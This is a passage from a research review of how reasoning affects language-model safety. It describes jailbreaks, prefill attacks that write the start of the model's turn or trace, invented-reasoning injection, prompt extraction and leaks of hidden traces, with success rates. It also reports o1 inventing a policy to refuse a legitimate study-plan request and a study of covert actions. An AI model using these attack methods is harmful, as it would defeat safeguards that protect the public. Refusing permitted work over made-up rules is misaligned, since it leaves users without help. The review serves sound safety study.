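Research on tool use, a different kind of decision, also supports rationalisation. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model wrote any reasoning, whether it would use a software tool. When they altered the model's activations to reverse that decision, it flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the new reasoning often justified the reversal.

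The trace still matters even when the outcome can be predicted early. Before the trace begins, a model's activations depend only on the prompt, so they are the same every time it receives that prompt and cannot explain why one run ends in refusal and another in compliance. The difference has to come from the tokens the model samples.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) measured how much of that difference the trace accounts for. For each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, they generated five traces and sampled five final answers from every trace. If one trace always led to compliance (a score of 1) and another always led to refusal (0), the standard deviation would be 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each trace. Fixing the trace substantially reduced the variation in all four models tested. In GPT-OSS-20B it left almost none, with an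 average standard deviation of 0.003.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the sentence that decided whether the model complied, using 32 prompts per model for which different reasoning traces had led to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B the outcome was settled gradually, but in an 8B model distilled from R1 the first sentence often decided it. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning gave average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 runs each, and they had a similar effect in another distilled R1 model.

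These findings are compatible with those of Ri and colleagues. The prompt determines the outcome in most cases, and the trace can determine it when the prompt does not. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that do not determine the outcome, so their sentence-level results do not show how common such prompts are.

Even when a model's reasoning trace determines whether its answer is harmful, the reasons stated in the trace may not be the cause. If two traces open with nearly synonymous phrases but lead to opposite answers, the openings contain no argument that could justify the difference, so the model may be responding to wording it associates with refusal or compliance. A trace and its answer are usually either both safe or both unsafe, but not always. In *SafeChain* (2025), unsafe traces led to unsafe answers 61% of the time in one set of results and 82% in another, while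 safe traces did so 4% and 12% of the time.

People also find it hard to predict the answer from the text. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) compared how well human readers, language models and a simple classifier could predict whether the final answer would be safe. The humans and language models read the complete trace, while the classifier saw only activations. The classifier did best, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 69 out of 100 for s1.1-7B on StrongREJECT, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano reading the text. The activations come from processing that same text, so the trace may still influence the answer, but in ways that a reader cannot easily see.

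The excuses themselves can affect whether a model complies. When Yong and Bach added self-jailbreaking sentences from s1.1-7B to harmful requests, the original Qwen model and models from other families complied. But the excuses were in the user's message, so the models may have treated them as information about the user. Yang and colleagues used rewritten traces to make a distilled model comply in 48% of cases. They noticed that these traces tended to leave out ethical objections, but did not test whether removing the objections alone would change the answer.

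Many harmful answers follow reasoning traces that contain no excuse, and the retrained s1.1 model often wrote an excuse and still refused, so an excuse is neither necessary nor sufficient for a harmful answer. An excuse could still make compliance more likely. Researchers could measure how much more likely using Yong and Bach's rewriting test, if they let the model finish after each version of the sentence and counted the harmful final answers.

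## When does reasoning make a model harder to attack?

Reasoning protects a model most when its developer has trained it to check requests against a safety policy, the policy clearly covers the request, and the attack does not target the reasoning itself. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's models, which have had this kind of training since o1. More reasoning cut the success rate of some attacks on these models to zero.

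### Deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment is a training method that teaches a model the text of a safety policy and how to reason about it before answering. In earlier methods, developers used written policies only to label example responses as good or bad, and the model had to infer the rules from the labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the new method in these steps:

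1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety-related prompt, OpenAI adds the relevant part of the policy to the model's instructions. The model writes a reasoning trace that refers to the policy, and then an answer.
3. A judge model with access to the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the rest, which leaves only the prompt, the trace and the answer.
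4. OpenAI trains the model to reproduce these traces and answers. The policy is no longer in the prompt, so the model has to learn what it says.
5. During reinforcement learning, the judge model scores new responses against the policy, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

People write the policy, but nobody has to label traces or answers by hand.

In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded request for help hiding from the police. In its reasoning trace, the model decodes the message, compares it with the policy on illegal behaviour and concludes that it must refuse. Reasoning can thus counter mismatched generalization by translating the request into plain language, which the safety training covers.

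OpenAI (2024), in the system card for o1, compared the model with GPT-4o, which answers without a reasoning trace. The figures are percentages:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests, safe response | 71.3 | 92.0 |
| Toxic conversations with real users, safe response | 94.5 | 98.0 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous, answered | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| Harmful requests with images, safe response | 99 | 96 |
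| Harmless requests with images, answered | 48 | 96 |

On difficult requests, o1 produced harmful output 8.0% of the time, compared with 28.7% for GPT-4o. It also answered more of the harmless requests, so the improvement didn't come just from refusing more often. But the two models differ in much more than reasoning, and OpenAI graded the responses against its own policy, which o1 had been trained on. The comparison therefore shows that the whole training process worked well by OpenAI's standards, but it doesn't show how much the reasoning trace contributed.

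Reasoning about a policy can also produce mistakes. When OpenAI checked 102,443 responses for deception, it flagged 91 in which the model had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In one case, o1 refused to help with a study plan for a university application because it had concluded in its reasoning trace that this would be cheating.

OpenAI later used deliberative alignment to train o3 and o4-mini on a policy against covert actions, and reports that the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Part of the drop may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested. Both models reasoned before and after the training, so the comparison tests the policy training rather than the effect of having a reasoning trace.

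### More reasoning against the same attack

A more direct test keeps the model fixed and varies how much it reasons. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They requested different levels of reasoning effort and measured the computation each model used to answer, known as inference-time compute. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them to expect any.

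Many of the tests used mathematics problems, where a program can check whether an attack worked. The prompt contained a marked block of text, written by the attacker, that the model was supposed to ignore. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply it by seven. In one attack, the block contained many examples of the model giving the wrong answer the attacker wanted. In another, a second model kept revising the text, with up to 25 attempts. A third attack, which required access to the model's parameters, optimised numerical inputs that did not correspond to real words.

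The results depended on the task:

| Task | What the attacker controls | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Text the model should ignore | Success usually falls towards zero |
| Answering from a web page | Instructions added to the page | Success falls to zero in most settings |
| Harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks | Wording of the prompt | Safety improves almost steadily |
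| Harmful requests with an attacker that adapts | Wording of the prompt | Little evidence of improvement |
| Identifying objects in altered images | Pixels of the image | Success falls a little, then levels off |

In a demanding test, Zaremba and colleagues applied 35 known jailbreaks to each of 60 harmful requests and averaged only the three or four most harmful responses per request (the worst 10%).

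In some of the mathematics tests, attacks at first succeeded more often as the model reasoned more, because a model that barely reasons may fail to follow the attacker's instructions. More reasoning made the optimised inputs less successful in nearly all tasks, but they still worked when the attacker could use enough of them.

Zaremba and colleagues had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. If every attempt at a given level has the same chance of success, that chance is 9.1% at the lowest level and 4.4% at the highest. The three levels in between each took about 16 attempts. Each of the five averages is based on only 20 successes.

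The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels. These prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. This comparison favours the highest level, because the prompts tried there had worked at a lower level, while those tried at the lowest had worked at a higher one.

Outside OpenAI, *Safety Paradox* (2026) found a similar benefit in GPT-OSS-120B, one of the company's open models. At high effort, one jailbreak had a 0.0% success rate against it, which the paper credits to deliberative alignment. Google's Gemma 4 26B gained much less. Its attack success rate fell from 98.8% to 76.3%, although it used more than 1,600 tokens of reasoning. Requesting more effort does not always produce more reasoning. Another model wrote only about 120 tokens at every effort setting, and the attack succeeded at least 93.7% of the time.

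An attacker can try to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found that this worked well on o1-mini but less well on o1-preview. A developer can detect the attack by looking for unusually short reasoning traces.

At every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often when the reasoning trace was among the longest 5% than when it was of typical length. This could be a form of refusal dilution, or difficult prompts might cause both long traces and mistakes. More reasoning helps on average, but a particular long trace may not be safer than a short one.

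### When the rule is unclear

At every level of reasoning, the attacker that adapted its wording succeeded within a few attempts. It usually removed the signs of bad intent and asked for related information that also has legitimate uses. The new request often did not violate OpenAI's policy, so a model that followed the policy perfectly would have answered it. The grader counted the answer as a failure because it judged the answer against the original harmful request.

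Rewriting requests in the past tense caused a similar problem. With many examples of compliance in the prompt, the attack success rate reached 25% for past-tense requests, compared with less than 5% for the original requests. More reasoning did not appear to help. One answer that counted as harmful described how people had plagiarised in the past, such as by copying text without citing it, which is information that teachers give students.

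Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to follow a safety rule under attack: the model must separate instructions from other text, a rule must exist, the model must know the rule, and it must apply the rule to an unfamiliar case. More reasoning helps mainly with applying the rule. In the mathematics tests, the instruction to ignore the marked text settles every case, so a model that reasons carefully can reach the right answer. If a policy doesn't settle whether an answer is harmful, more reasoning can lead to either conclusion.

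The researchers therefore regard many of these successful attacks as a mismatch between the grader and the policy rather than a loss of robustness. This fairly describes the model's behaviour, but the risk remains because an attacker can still get useful information from an innocent-sounding request.

OpenAI found the same weakness in o3, which it had trained to decide between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. The model refused the more suspicious version but answered the neutral one in full.

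For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the policy reasoning of deliberative alignment but changed what training rewards. The new method, called safe completion, judges how harmful the answer is instead of what the user seems to intend:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while a general overview without dangerous details might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model can therefore earn a good reward without correctly guessing the user's intent.

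On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points for requests with unclear intent and 10 points for malicious ones. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was also more capable than o3, so Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with the old method and one with the new method, safe completion. Safe completion again improved safety when intent was unclear, but the two models were about equally safe on malicious requests. Both matched models reason, so the gain came from safe completion's better rule rather than from more reasoning.

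OpenAI's newer models resist jailbreaks better still. On jailbreaks that ask for help with cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests left out the filters that protect the public service. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes Astra's resistance to training against models that generate attacks, so it is not clear how much policy reasoning contributes. In a separate test of whether users could override higher-priority instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks. That fits the pattern of near-perfect results where the rule is clear, although the attacks in the two tests may not be equally strong.

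### The RICH hypothesis

More reasoning did little to protect against altered images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate against a version of o1 that reads images fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. Ambiguity cannot explain why the drop was so small, because the correct answer for these images is clear.

McDonald and colleagues propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra compute during inference protects a model more when its training data resembles the parts of the attacked input. A model has to understand an input before it can apply a rule to it. In one example, a small model described an altered picture of a waterbird as a person swimming. Working from that description, Claude misidentified the object, even with extended reasoning.

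The researchers tested the idea on three versions of LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images. The attacker altered the pixels step by step until the model misreported an object's shape, colour or texture. As a simple way to add computing, the researchers repeated an instruction that told the model to trust a written description over the image. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed, with a limit of 100:

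| Earlier training on altered images | No instruction | Instruction repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The most robust version gained by far the most, as the hypothesis predicts. However, repeating an instruction is not the same as reasoning.

A test with step-by-step reasoning gave weaker support. On 200 altered images, reasoning raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for the version with no special training, from 56.0% to 65.5% with light training, and from 62.0% to 73.0% with extensive training. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two as real improvements because the first missed their strict threshold for statistical significance. But the gain with no special training was only six images smaller than the gain with light training. Two much larger models without the special training gained 0.5 and 5.0 points.

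The last test used InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model that combines GPT-OSS-20B with a component that reads images. Thousands of tokens of reasoning significantly improved accuracy on altered images only after the researchers had trained the image component to resist such changes. However, the most robust models did not always gain the most, since some training settings gave higher accuracy on altered images before reasoning but smaller gains from it. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the possible benefit.

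### Can RICH explain GPT-OSS and Qwen3?

The RICH hypothesis can explain at most part of why GPT-OSS usually becomes safer with more reasoning while some Qwen3 models become less safe. McDonald and colleagues tested only attacks on images, not text jailbreaks, and did not compare Qwen3 with thinking mode on and off. The hypothesis would fit if GPT-OSS's safety training had included more examples resembling jailbreaks, but outsiders can't check this.

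The hypothesis also predicts that reasoning will do little for the safety of a poorly prepared model, not that it will make the model less safe. A model's safety without reasoning doesn't predict the effect well either, since reasoning made Qwen3-32B less safe, although it was relatively safe without it, and made GLM-4.5-Air safer, although it was not.

What a model has learned to do in its trace seems to better explain whether reasoning makes it harder to attack. A model trained to check a policy may use extra reasoning to look for violations, while one trained mainly on mathematics and code may use it to work out an answer. Mao and colleagues tested R2D, a method that trains a model to reason about safety, on Qwen3-8B. The average attack success rate fell from 41.7% to 13.5%, so nothing about Qwen3 prevents it from reasoning safely. However, the model's average score on reasoning tests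 also fell, from 81.3% to 61.4%. Mao and colleagues did not compare the trained model with thinking on and off, so their results do not show whether the trace itself had become protective.

Policy training may also work partly before the reasoning trace begins. Ri and colleagues found that the signal predicting refusal rises sharply near the end of the prompt in all four of their models, including GPT-OSS-20B. Since reasoning also made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more harmless requests, part of its safety gain may come from general caution.

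### Why studies reach opposite conclusions

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) suggests that studies disagree because they use different attacks. Those that find reasoning harms safety often target the reasoning itself, while those that find it improves safety use general jailbreaks. This pattern holds for OpenAI's models. High reasoning effort protected GPT-OSS-120B completely in *Safety Paradox*, but *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that more effort gave GPT-OSS no extra protection against attacks on its reasoning. Two of those attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time at every effort setting. Zhao and colleagues also found no clear benefit from more effort in GPT-5-mini when the attack filled the reasoning trace with a puzzle.

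The type of attack does not fully explain whether reasoning makes a model safer, because Qwen3 also became less safe under general jailbreaks when thinking was on. Safety training explains more of the difference. Reasoning most clearly protects models that learned to reason about a policy, and it most reduces safety in models like those of Yong and Bach, which learned to reason without any safety examples.

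Reasoning also has mixed effects on safety outside jailbreak research. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tests plans for robots. Thinking raised the safety score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by 37.4 points but lowered those of two Qwen3 models by 4.9 and 12.5 points. Each model's ability to make workable plans rose or fell with its safety score, so some of the difference may reflect planning skill rather than caution.

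Studies also differ in what they test and score. Counting harmful reasoning traces makes reasoning look more dangerous. Testing only harmful requests can make it look more protective, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Many of the studies in which attack success fell to zero used wrong sums or instructions planted on a web page, where the right response is always clear. These results are good evidence that reasoning helps a model follow a clear rule, but weaker evidence that it will refuse a harmful request disguised as a legitimate one.

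## What changes when outsiders can read or write the reasoning trace?

Outsiders who can read a reasoning trace may find harmful material in it even when the model refuses in its final answer. If outsiders can write the opening of the model's turn, they can often stop the model from refusing. Some companies now hide traces and no longer let outsiders write part of the model's turn. These restrictions reduce the risk but make it harder for users and researchers to check how a model reached its answer.

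### Three kinds of access

Outsiders who can read the trace see everything the model wrote before its answer, though reading it doesn't change what the model does. A model may work out dangerous instructions or repeat a confidential password in its trace, then correctly leave them out of the answer.

An attacker who can supply part of the trace can make the model continue from a conclusion it did not reach, such as "this request is allowed." The model may then plan its answer without checking the request.

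An outsider who supplies the opening of the final answer can bypass the reasoning altogether. The model may then continue a reply that already appears to comply, without first reasoning about whether to refuse.

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer has all three kinds of access, while a company that hosts a model can choose which to offer. Response prefixes also have ordinary uses. Anthropic recommended that developers use them to enforce a fixed format, skip introductions and keep a character consistent in role-play, but did not support them when Claude's extended thinking was on.

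### Longer reasoning with the trace hidden or visible

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether small open models gain robustness from longer reasoning, as OpenAI had found for o1, and whether the gain survives when attackers can read the trace. They used 12 reasoning models with 7B to 32B parameters, including Qwen and Phi models and models distilled from R1. They set trace lengths between 100 and 16,000 tokens. When a model reached the set length, they ended the trace and asked for the final answer. When it tried to stop early, they added a word that prompted it to continue.

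The models faced three kinds of attack. In prompt injection, the text a model is working on contains an unrelated instruction, which the model should ignore. In prompt extraction, a user tries to obtain a secret key from the model's confidential instructions. The third kind used harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. The table gives examples of how robustness, the share of attacks a model resisted, changed as the trace grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

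| Attack | Judging only the answer | Judging only the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B: about 35% to 75% | Distilled R1 14B: about 90% to below 20% |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B: about 60% to 80% | Distilled R1 14B: down by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B: about 70% throughout | Several models: down by 20% to 40% |

The examples come from different models, but averages across all 12 show the same pattern. With longer reasoning, the answers were more robust to injection and extraction and about as robust as before to harmful requests. The traces were less robust to all three.

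As in OpenAI's tests, reasoning helped most when the prompt gave the model a clear rule. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for reasoning to help much. Their shortest traces had 100 tokens, so their finding that longer traces made little difference for harmful requests doesn't conflict with the small increase in harmful answers when Qwen3's thinking mode is switched on.

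The trace results don't take the model's final answer into account. A model therefore fails the extraction test if its trace repeats the secret key, even in reasoning that concludes the key should not be revealed. Wu and colleagues point out that the danger in practice depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants to change the model's output, and gains little if the model discusses the instruction in its trace but doesn't follow it. The largest drop in the table is therefore the least worrying. But a secret key in a visible trace is a real leak, and detailed harmful instructions in a trace can help an attacker even if the model then refuses.

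### Why a longer trace is more likely to contain something harmful

The formula for repeated jailbreak attempts also applies to the steps of a trace. If each step independently has a chance *p* of containing harmful content, the chance that *n* steps contain some is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1%, the chance is about 9.5% for 100 steps and 63% for 1,000 steps.

In real traces, each step depends on the text before it, so steps are not independent. A model that has started to write harmful instructions will probably continue, and one that has started to refuse is unlikely to write any, so harmful steps cluster in some traces. For example, if 10% of the steps are harmful in one trace out of every hundred, and none are harmful in the other 99, the average is still 0.1% per step, but only 1% of traces can contain harmful content, however long they get.

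The version in Wu and colleagues' paper assumes that every step carries a risk of at least *p*, whatever came before. This makes the formula a lower bound without requiring the steps to be independent. This assumption can fail too, since the risk may drop to almost nothing once the model has settled on a refusal.

Without either assumption, we can conclude only that the chance of a trace containing harmful text cannot fall as the trace grows, because new text doesn't remove what is already there. This is true of any text, so only experiments can show how fast the risk rises in practice. Some of the measured rise may also come from judging errors, because a longer trace gives a judge model more text to flag by mistake.

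### What hiding the trace does not prevent

A reasoning trace can cause harm even if nobody reads it. Many models can now use software tools while they reason, so an attacker who influences the trace might trigger an action before the model writes its answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools from within the trace, then testing them with planted instructions. A Phi-4 reasoning model resisted all the attacks with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% with 8,000. The models had no built-in ability to call tools, so the result shows that the problem is possible, but not how common it is in commercial products.

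Attackers can also extract hidden traces. Wu and colleagues cite a Gray Swan contest in which participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. The success rate was low, but a single success could expose a secret.

Anthropic encrypts Claude's traces and has callers send them back with each new message, so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, users could get Claude to decrypt and print a trace by editing the conversation that came before it. The service now checks whether anything before the trace has changed. If so, it returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this, removes the trace. The check applies to all accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to new accounts for several earlier models.

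### Writing the start of the model's turn

Li and colleagues tested 32 open models by placing the same text either at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the model's turn. Text at the start of the model's turn became the opening of the answer when thinking mode was off and the opening of the reasoning trace when it was on.

The text's position made a large difference. At the end of the prompt, the text raised the average attack success rate by only 5.0 points with thinking off and 2.8 with it on. At the start of the model's turn, it raised the rate by 41.4 and 34.6 points. With thinking off, the stronger form of the text multiplied the average rate by 3.4. If this is the same change as the 41.4-point increase, the rate rose from about 17% to 59%. In the most extreme case, the rate for Seed-OSS-36B rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

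Under the stronger attack on the model's turn, the average rate of harmful responses was 5.8 points lower with thinking mode than without it. The two averages cover partly different sets of models, because many of the 32 have only one mode, but the contrast also appears within single models. On AdvBench, GPT-OSS-120B's responses were harmful 0% of the time when the attacker's text opened its trace and 35.2% of the time when the text opened a direct answer. Li and colleagues show examples in which a model continued reasoning after the attacker's text and then rejected the harmful plan.

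Thinking mode protected the final answer better than it protected the trace. The table shows average harmful-output rates on SORRY-Bench for nine models with thinking on, under the stronger form of the attack.

| Position of the attacker's text | Unsafe trace (%) | Unsafe answer (%) | Either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the user's prompt | 6.7 | 8.5 | 11.8 |
| Start of the trace | 26.0 | 16.6 | 32.5 |

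Moving the text into the trace almost quadrupled the rate of harmful traces but only doubled the rate of harmful answers. In nearly half of the failures in the second row (15.9 of the 32.5 points), a safe answer followed a harmful trace.

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), from FAR.AI, reports a larger test of supplied openings on 50 open models. The researchers used 179 clearly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they tried 23 kinds of opening text, each in five versions, and counted the request as a success if any of the 115 attempts worked. An attempt worked only if two judge models both rated the response as strongly helpful to an attacker.

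In the main comparison of recent large models, the attack success rate approached 100% for nearly all of them and reached 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. The number of attempts explains some of this, since an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful response to 83% of requests in 115 tries with no supplied text. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones, and in one Qwen series they were less resistant.

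When the supplied text was placed at the start of the trace, successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking typically produced harmful content almost entirely within the trace, often followed by a refusal. The researchers read examples and found that this content was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or working code. At least in these examples, the judges were not just flagging traces that discussed a request before rejecting it.

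GPT-OSS-120B was much harder to attack through its trace. Starting the trace with generic text succeeded on 25% of requests, because the model usually still explained why the request was not allowed and then refused. When the researchers left the trace empty and supplied the start of the answer instead, the attack succeeded on at least 99% of requests. Most of the model's resistance therefore depended on being able to reason before answering.

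Skipping the trace also lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on a mathematics benchmark, normally 96.2%, by 10 to 54 points depending on the supplied text. This loss may matter little to an attacker whose request calls for facts rather than difficult reasoning. The researchers also wrote an opening for the trace that imitated the model's own safety check and approved the request. This opening lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points and succeeded on 92.2% of requests, so training a model to check requests gives little protection if the attacker can write the result of the check.

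### Commercial services and recent open models

Li and colleagues also tried supplied openings on commercial models. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench.

| Model | No attack (%) | Supplied opening (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, text completion | 40.6 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat | 1.7 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5 | 75.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5 | 7.3 |
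| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The models ranked in the same order on XSTest's unsafe prompts. Gemini 3 Flash had a lower rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without an attack but a rate 80 points higher under attack, so a low initial rate did not predict resistance.

However, the models may not have faced equal attacks. DeepSeek and Anthropic officially supported response prefixes at the time, and Li and colleagues sent messages with the same structure to the other companies' models. Li and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI's service treated the text as the start of a new answer or as a finished earlier message. GPT-5.2's result shows that this method failed against OpenAI's service, but not how the model would behave if an attacker could write the start of its response. Grok's low rate came partly from a separate safety mechanism that returned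 error messages.

Companies can also stop supporting response prefixes. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a notice for software developers, states that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the attack while prefixes were still available, so its low rate did not depend on this restriction.

DeepSeek still offered the feature in May 2026. Struppek and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the company's official service and reached a 99.6% success rate with a supplied opening that made it look as if the model had already judged the request safe. The attack also used the system message, which contains a developer's instructions to the model before the conversation starts.

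The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish its weights. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they supplied the opening of its answer, it gave harmful help with up to 99.4% of requests. That is the highest rate they report, not an average, but the attack worked in every threat domain they tested. They used the same short text for every request, so an attacker would not need to write a new one each time.

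Kimi K3.1 Pro had the second-lowest compliance rate in Arena's ranking of open models. That ranking measures how a model responds when it starts its own turn, so it is weak evidence of how the model responds when someone else writes the start.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities before release. This precaution does not rely on refusal. A supplied opening can remove a refusal, but it can't give the model knowledge or skills it lacks. FAR.AI still got harmful help with cyberattacks, although a high compliance rate does not show how capable that help was.

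### Why models continue text they did not write

A language model receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where the user's message ends and the model's turn begins, but nothing records who wrote the text after a marker.

Li and colleagues argue that training makes models treat text before the marker differently from text after it. Safety training includes many harmful user messages followed by refusals, so the model learns to judge what comes before the marker. It learns to produce what comes after, but few training examples have the model's own turn start harmfully and then change course. It therefore tends to continue a supplied opening instead of evaluating it.

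They also offer a simplified mathematical argument based on attention. A model often pays most attention to the most recent text. In a toy example, suppose the latest segment gets 90% of the attention and two earlier segments get 5% each. Give the attacker's text a harm score of 1 and everything else a score of 0:

- attacker's text at the end of the prompt, with the markers after it: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
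- attacker's text at the start of the model's turn, after the markers: 0.90 × 1 = 0.90

The same words have 18 times as much influence in the second position. This can explain why the model starts to comply, but it explains the rest of a long response less convincingly, because the model's own words soon become the most recent text. Li and colleagues suggest that attention patterns stay stable from one token to the next, so a response that has turned harmful tends to stay harmful.

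Models may not rely much on the markers that label text as the user's message or the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a classifier to detect from a model's activations whether it represents text as the user's message, its own reasoning or something else. They trained it on identical passages placed inside different markers, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. In a conversation about gardening with GPT-OSS-20B, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was marked as the user's. The model seemed to recognise its reasoning by its style.

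An attacker without access to the reasoning trace can still get some of the effect of writing it. Ye and colleagues put invented reasoning into ordinary user messages and tested six OpenAI models on StrongREJECT. Direct requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. With the invented reasoning, the success rate rose to between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models, and above 80% for o4-mini and the two GPT-OSS models.

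Two further tests indicate that style mattered more than argument. Absurd reasons for complying worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When the researchers reworded the invented reasoning to make the same argument without sounding like the model, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Li and colleagues may have gained so little by adding imitation reasoning to the user's prompt because they used the same generic style for every model, whereas Ye and colleagues imitated each target's style. The studies also used different models and judges, so style is unlikely to be the only reason. OpenAI hides the raw traces of o4-mini and GPT-5, but the imitation still worked on them, though less well on GPT-5.

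### The case for and against showing traces

The main safety argument for hiding a trace is that it may contain material that the answer withholds. Anthropic adds that traces can include private information, which a shared or leaked transcript would expose, and that competitors can train their own models on them. It warns that such models can gain dangerous capabilities without the original model's safeguards. This warning is plausible, since the models distilled from R1 were often less safe than the models they started from. Hiding traces is also in Anthropic's commercial interest, because it makes the company's models harder to copy.

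Developers who use Claude now see little of its reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe settings that return an empty field or, for some models, short progress updates between tool calls. The checks on edited conversations also affect legitimate software, such as programs that shorten long conversations or change the available tools partway through. Developers have to adapt these programs or let the model continue without its earlier reasoning.

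Users lose a way to find mistakes when the reasoning trace is hidden. When o1 invented a policy and refused to help with a study plan, the trace showed the reason. A user who saw only the refusal could not have known that it was based on a policy that didn't exist. Summaries and progress updates help, but users can't check what they leave out.

Safety researchers lose more when reasoning traces are hidden. Yong and Bach could identify self-jailbreaking, and Mao and colleagues could locate where the reasoning went wrong, because both groups could read the traces of open models. Outsiders can't repeat this work on a model that returns only its answer, and they can't tell whether a safe answer followed safe reasoning or a detailed harmful plan.

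Chan and colleagues found that people find it hard to predict from a visible trace whether the answer will be safe, so the trace is an imperfect explanation. Researchers therefore lose less information when traces are hidden than they would if traces reliably showed why a model acted as it did, but they still lose evidence that they can't get from answers alone.

Companies have a good case for hiding raw traces from the general public when a hosted model can give dangerous technical help. The case for hiding them from independent safety testers is much weaker, because a company could give vetted testers access without publishing the traces. Developers of open models don't have this choice, since anyone who downloads the model can read its traces and write text into the model's turn.

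Hiding traces also makes it hard to measure the risk that hiding them is meant to reduce. Wu and colleagues showed that longer traces leaked more in small open models, but they could not determine whether the same is true of OpenAI's models.

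## Do non-English prompts produce more harmful output?

Many models give harmful answers more often in other languages than in English, especially in low-resource languages. But Grok and DeepSeek models are often least safe in English. Few studies have compared reasoning models across languages. Most tests also use translated requests, which can lose their harmful meaning or stop making sense.

### The 2023 findings

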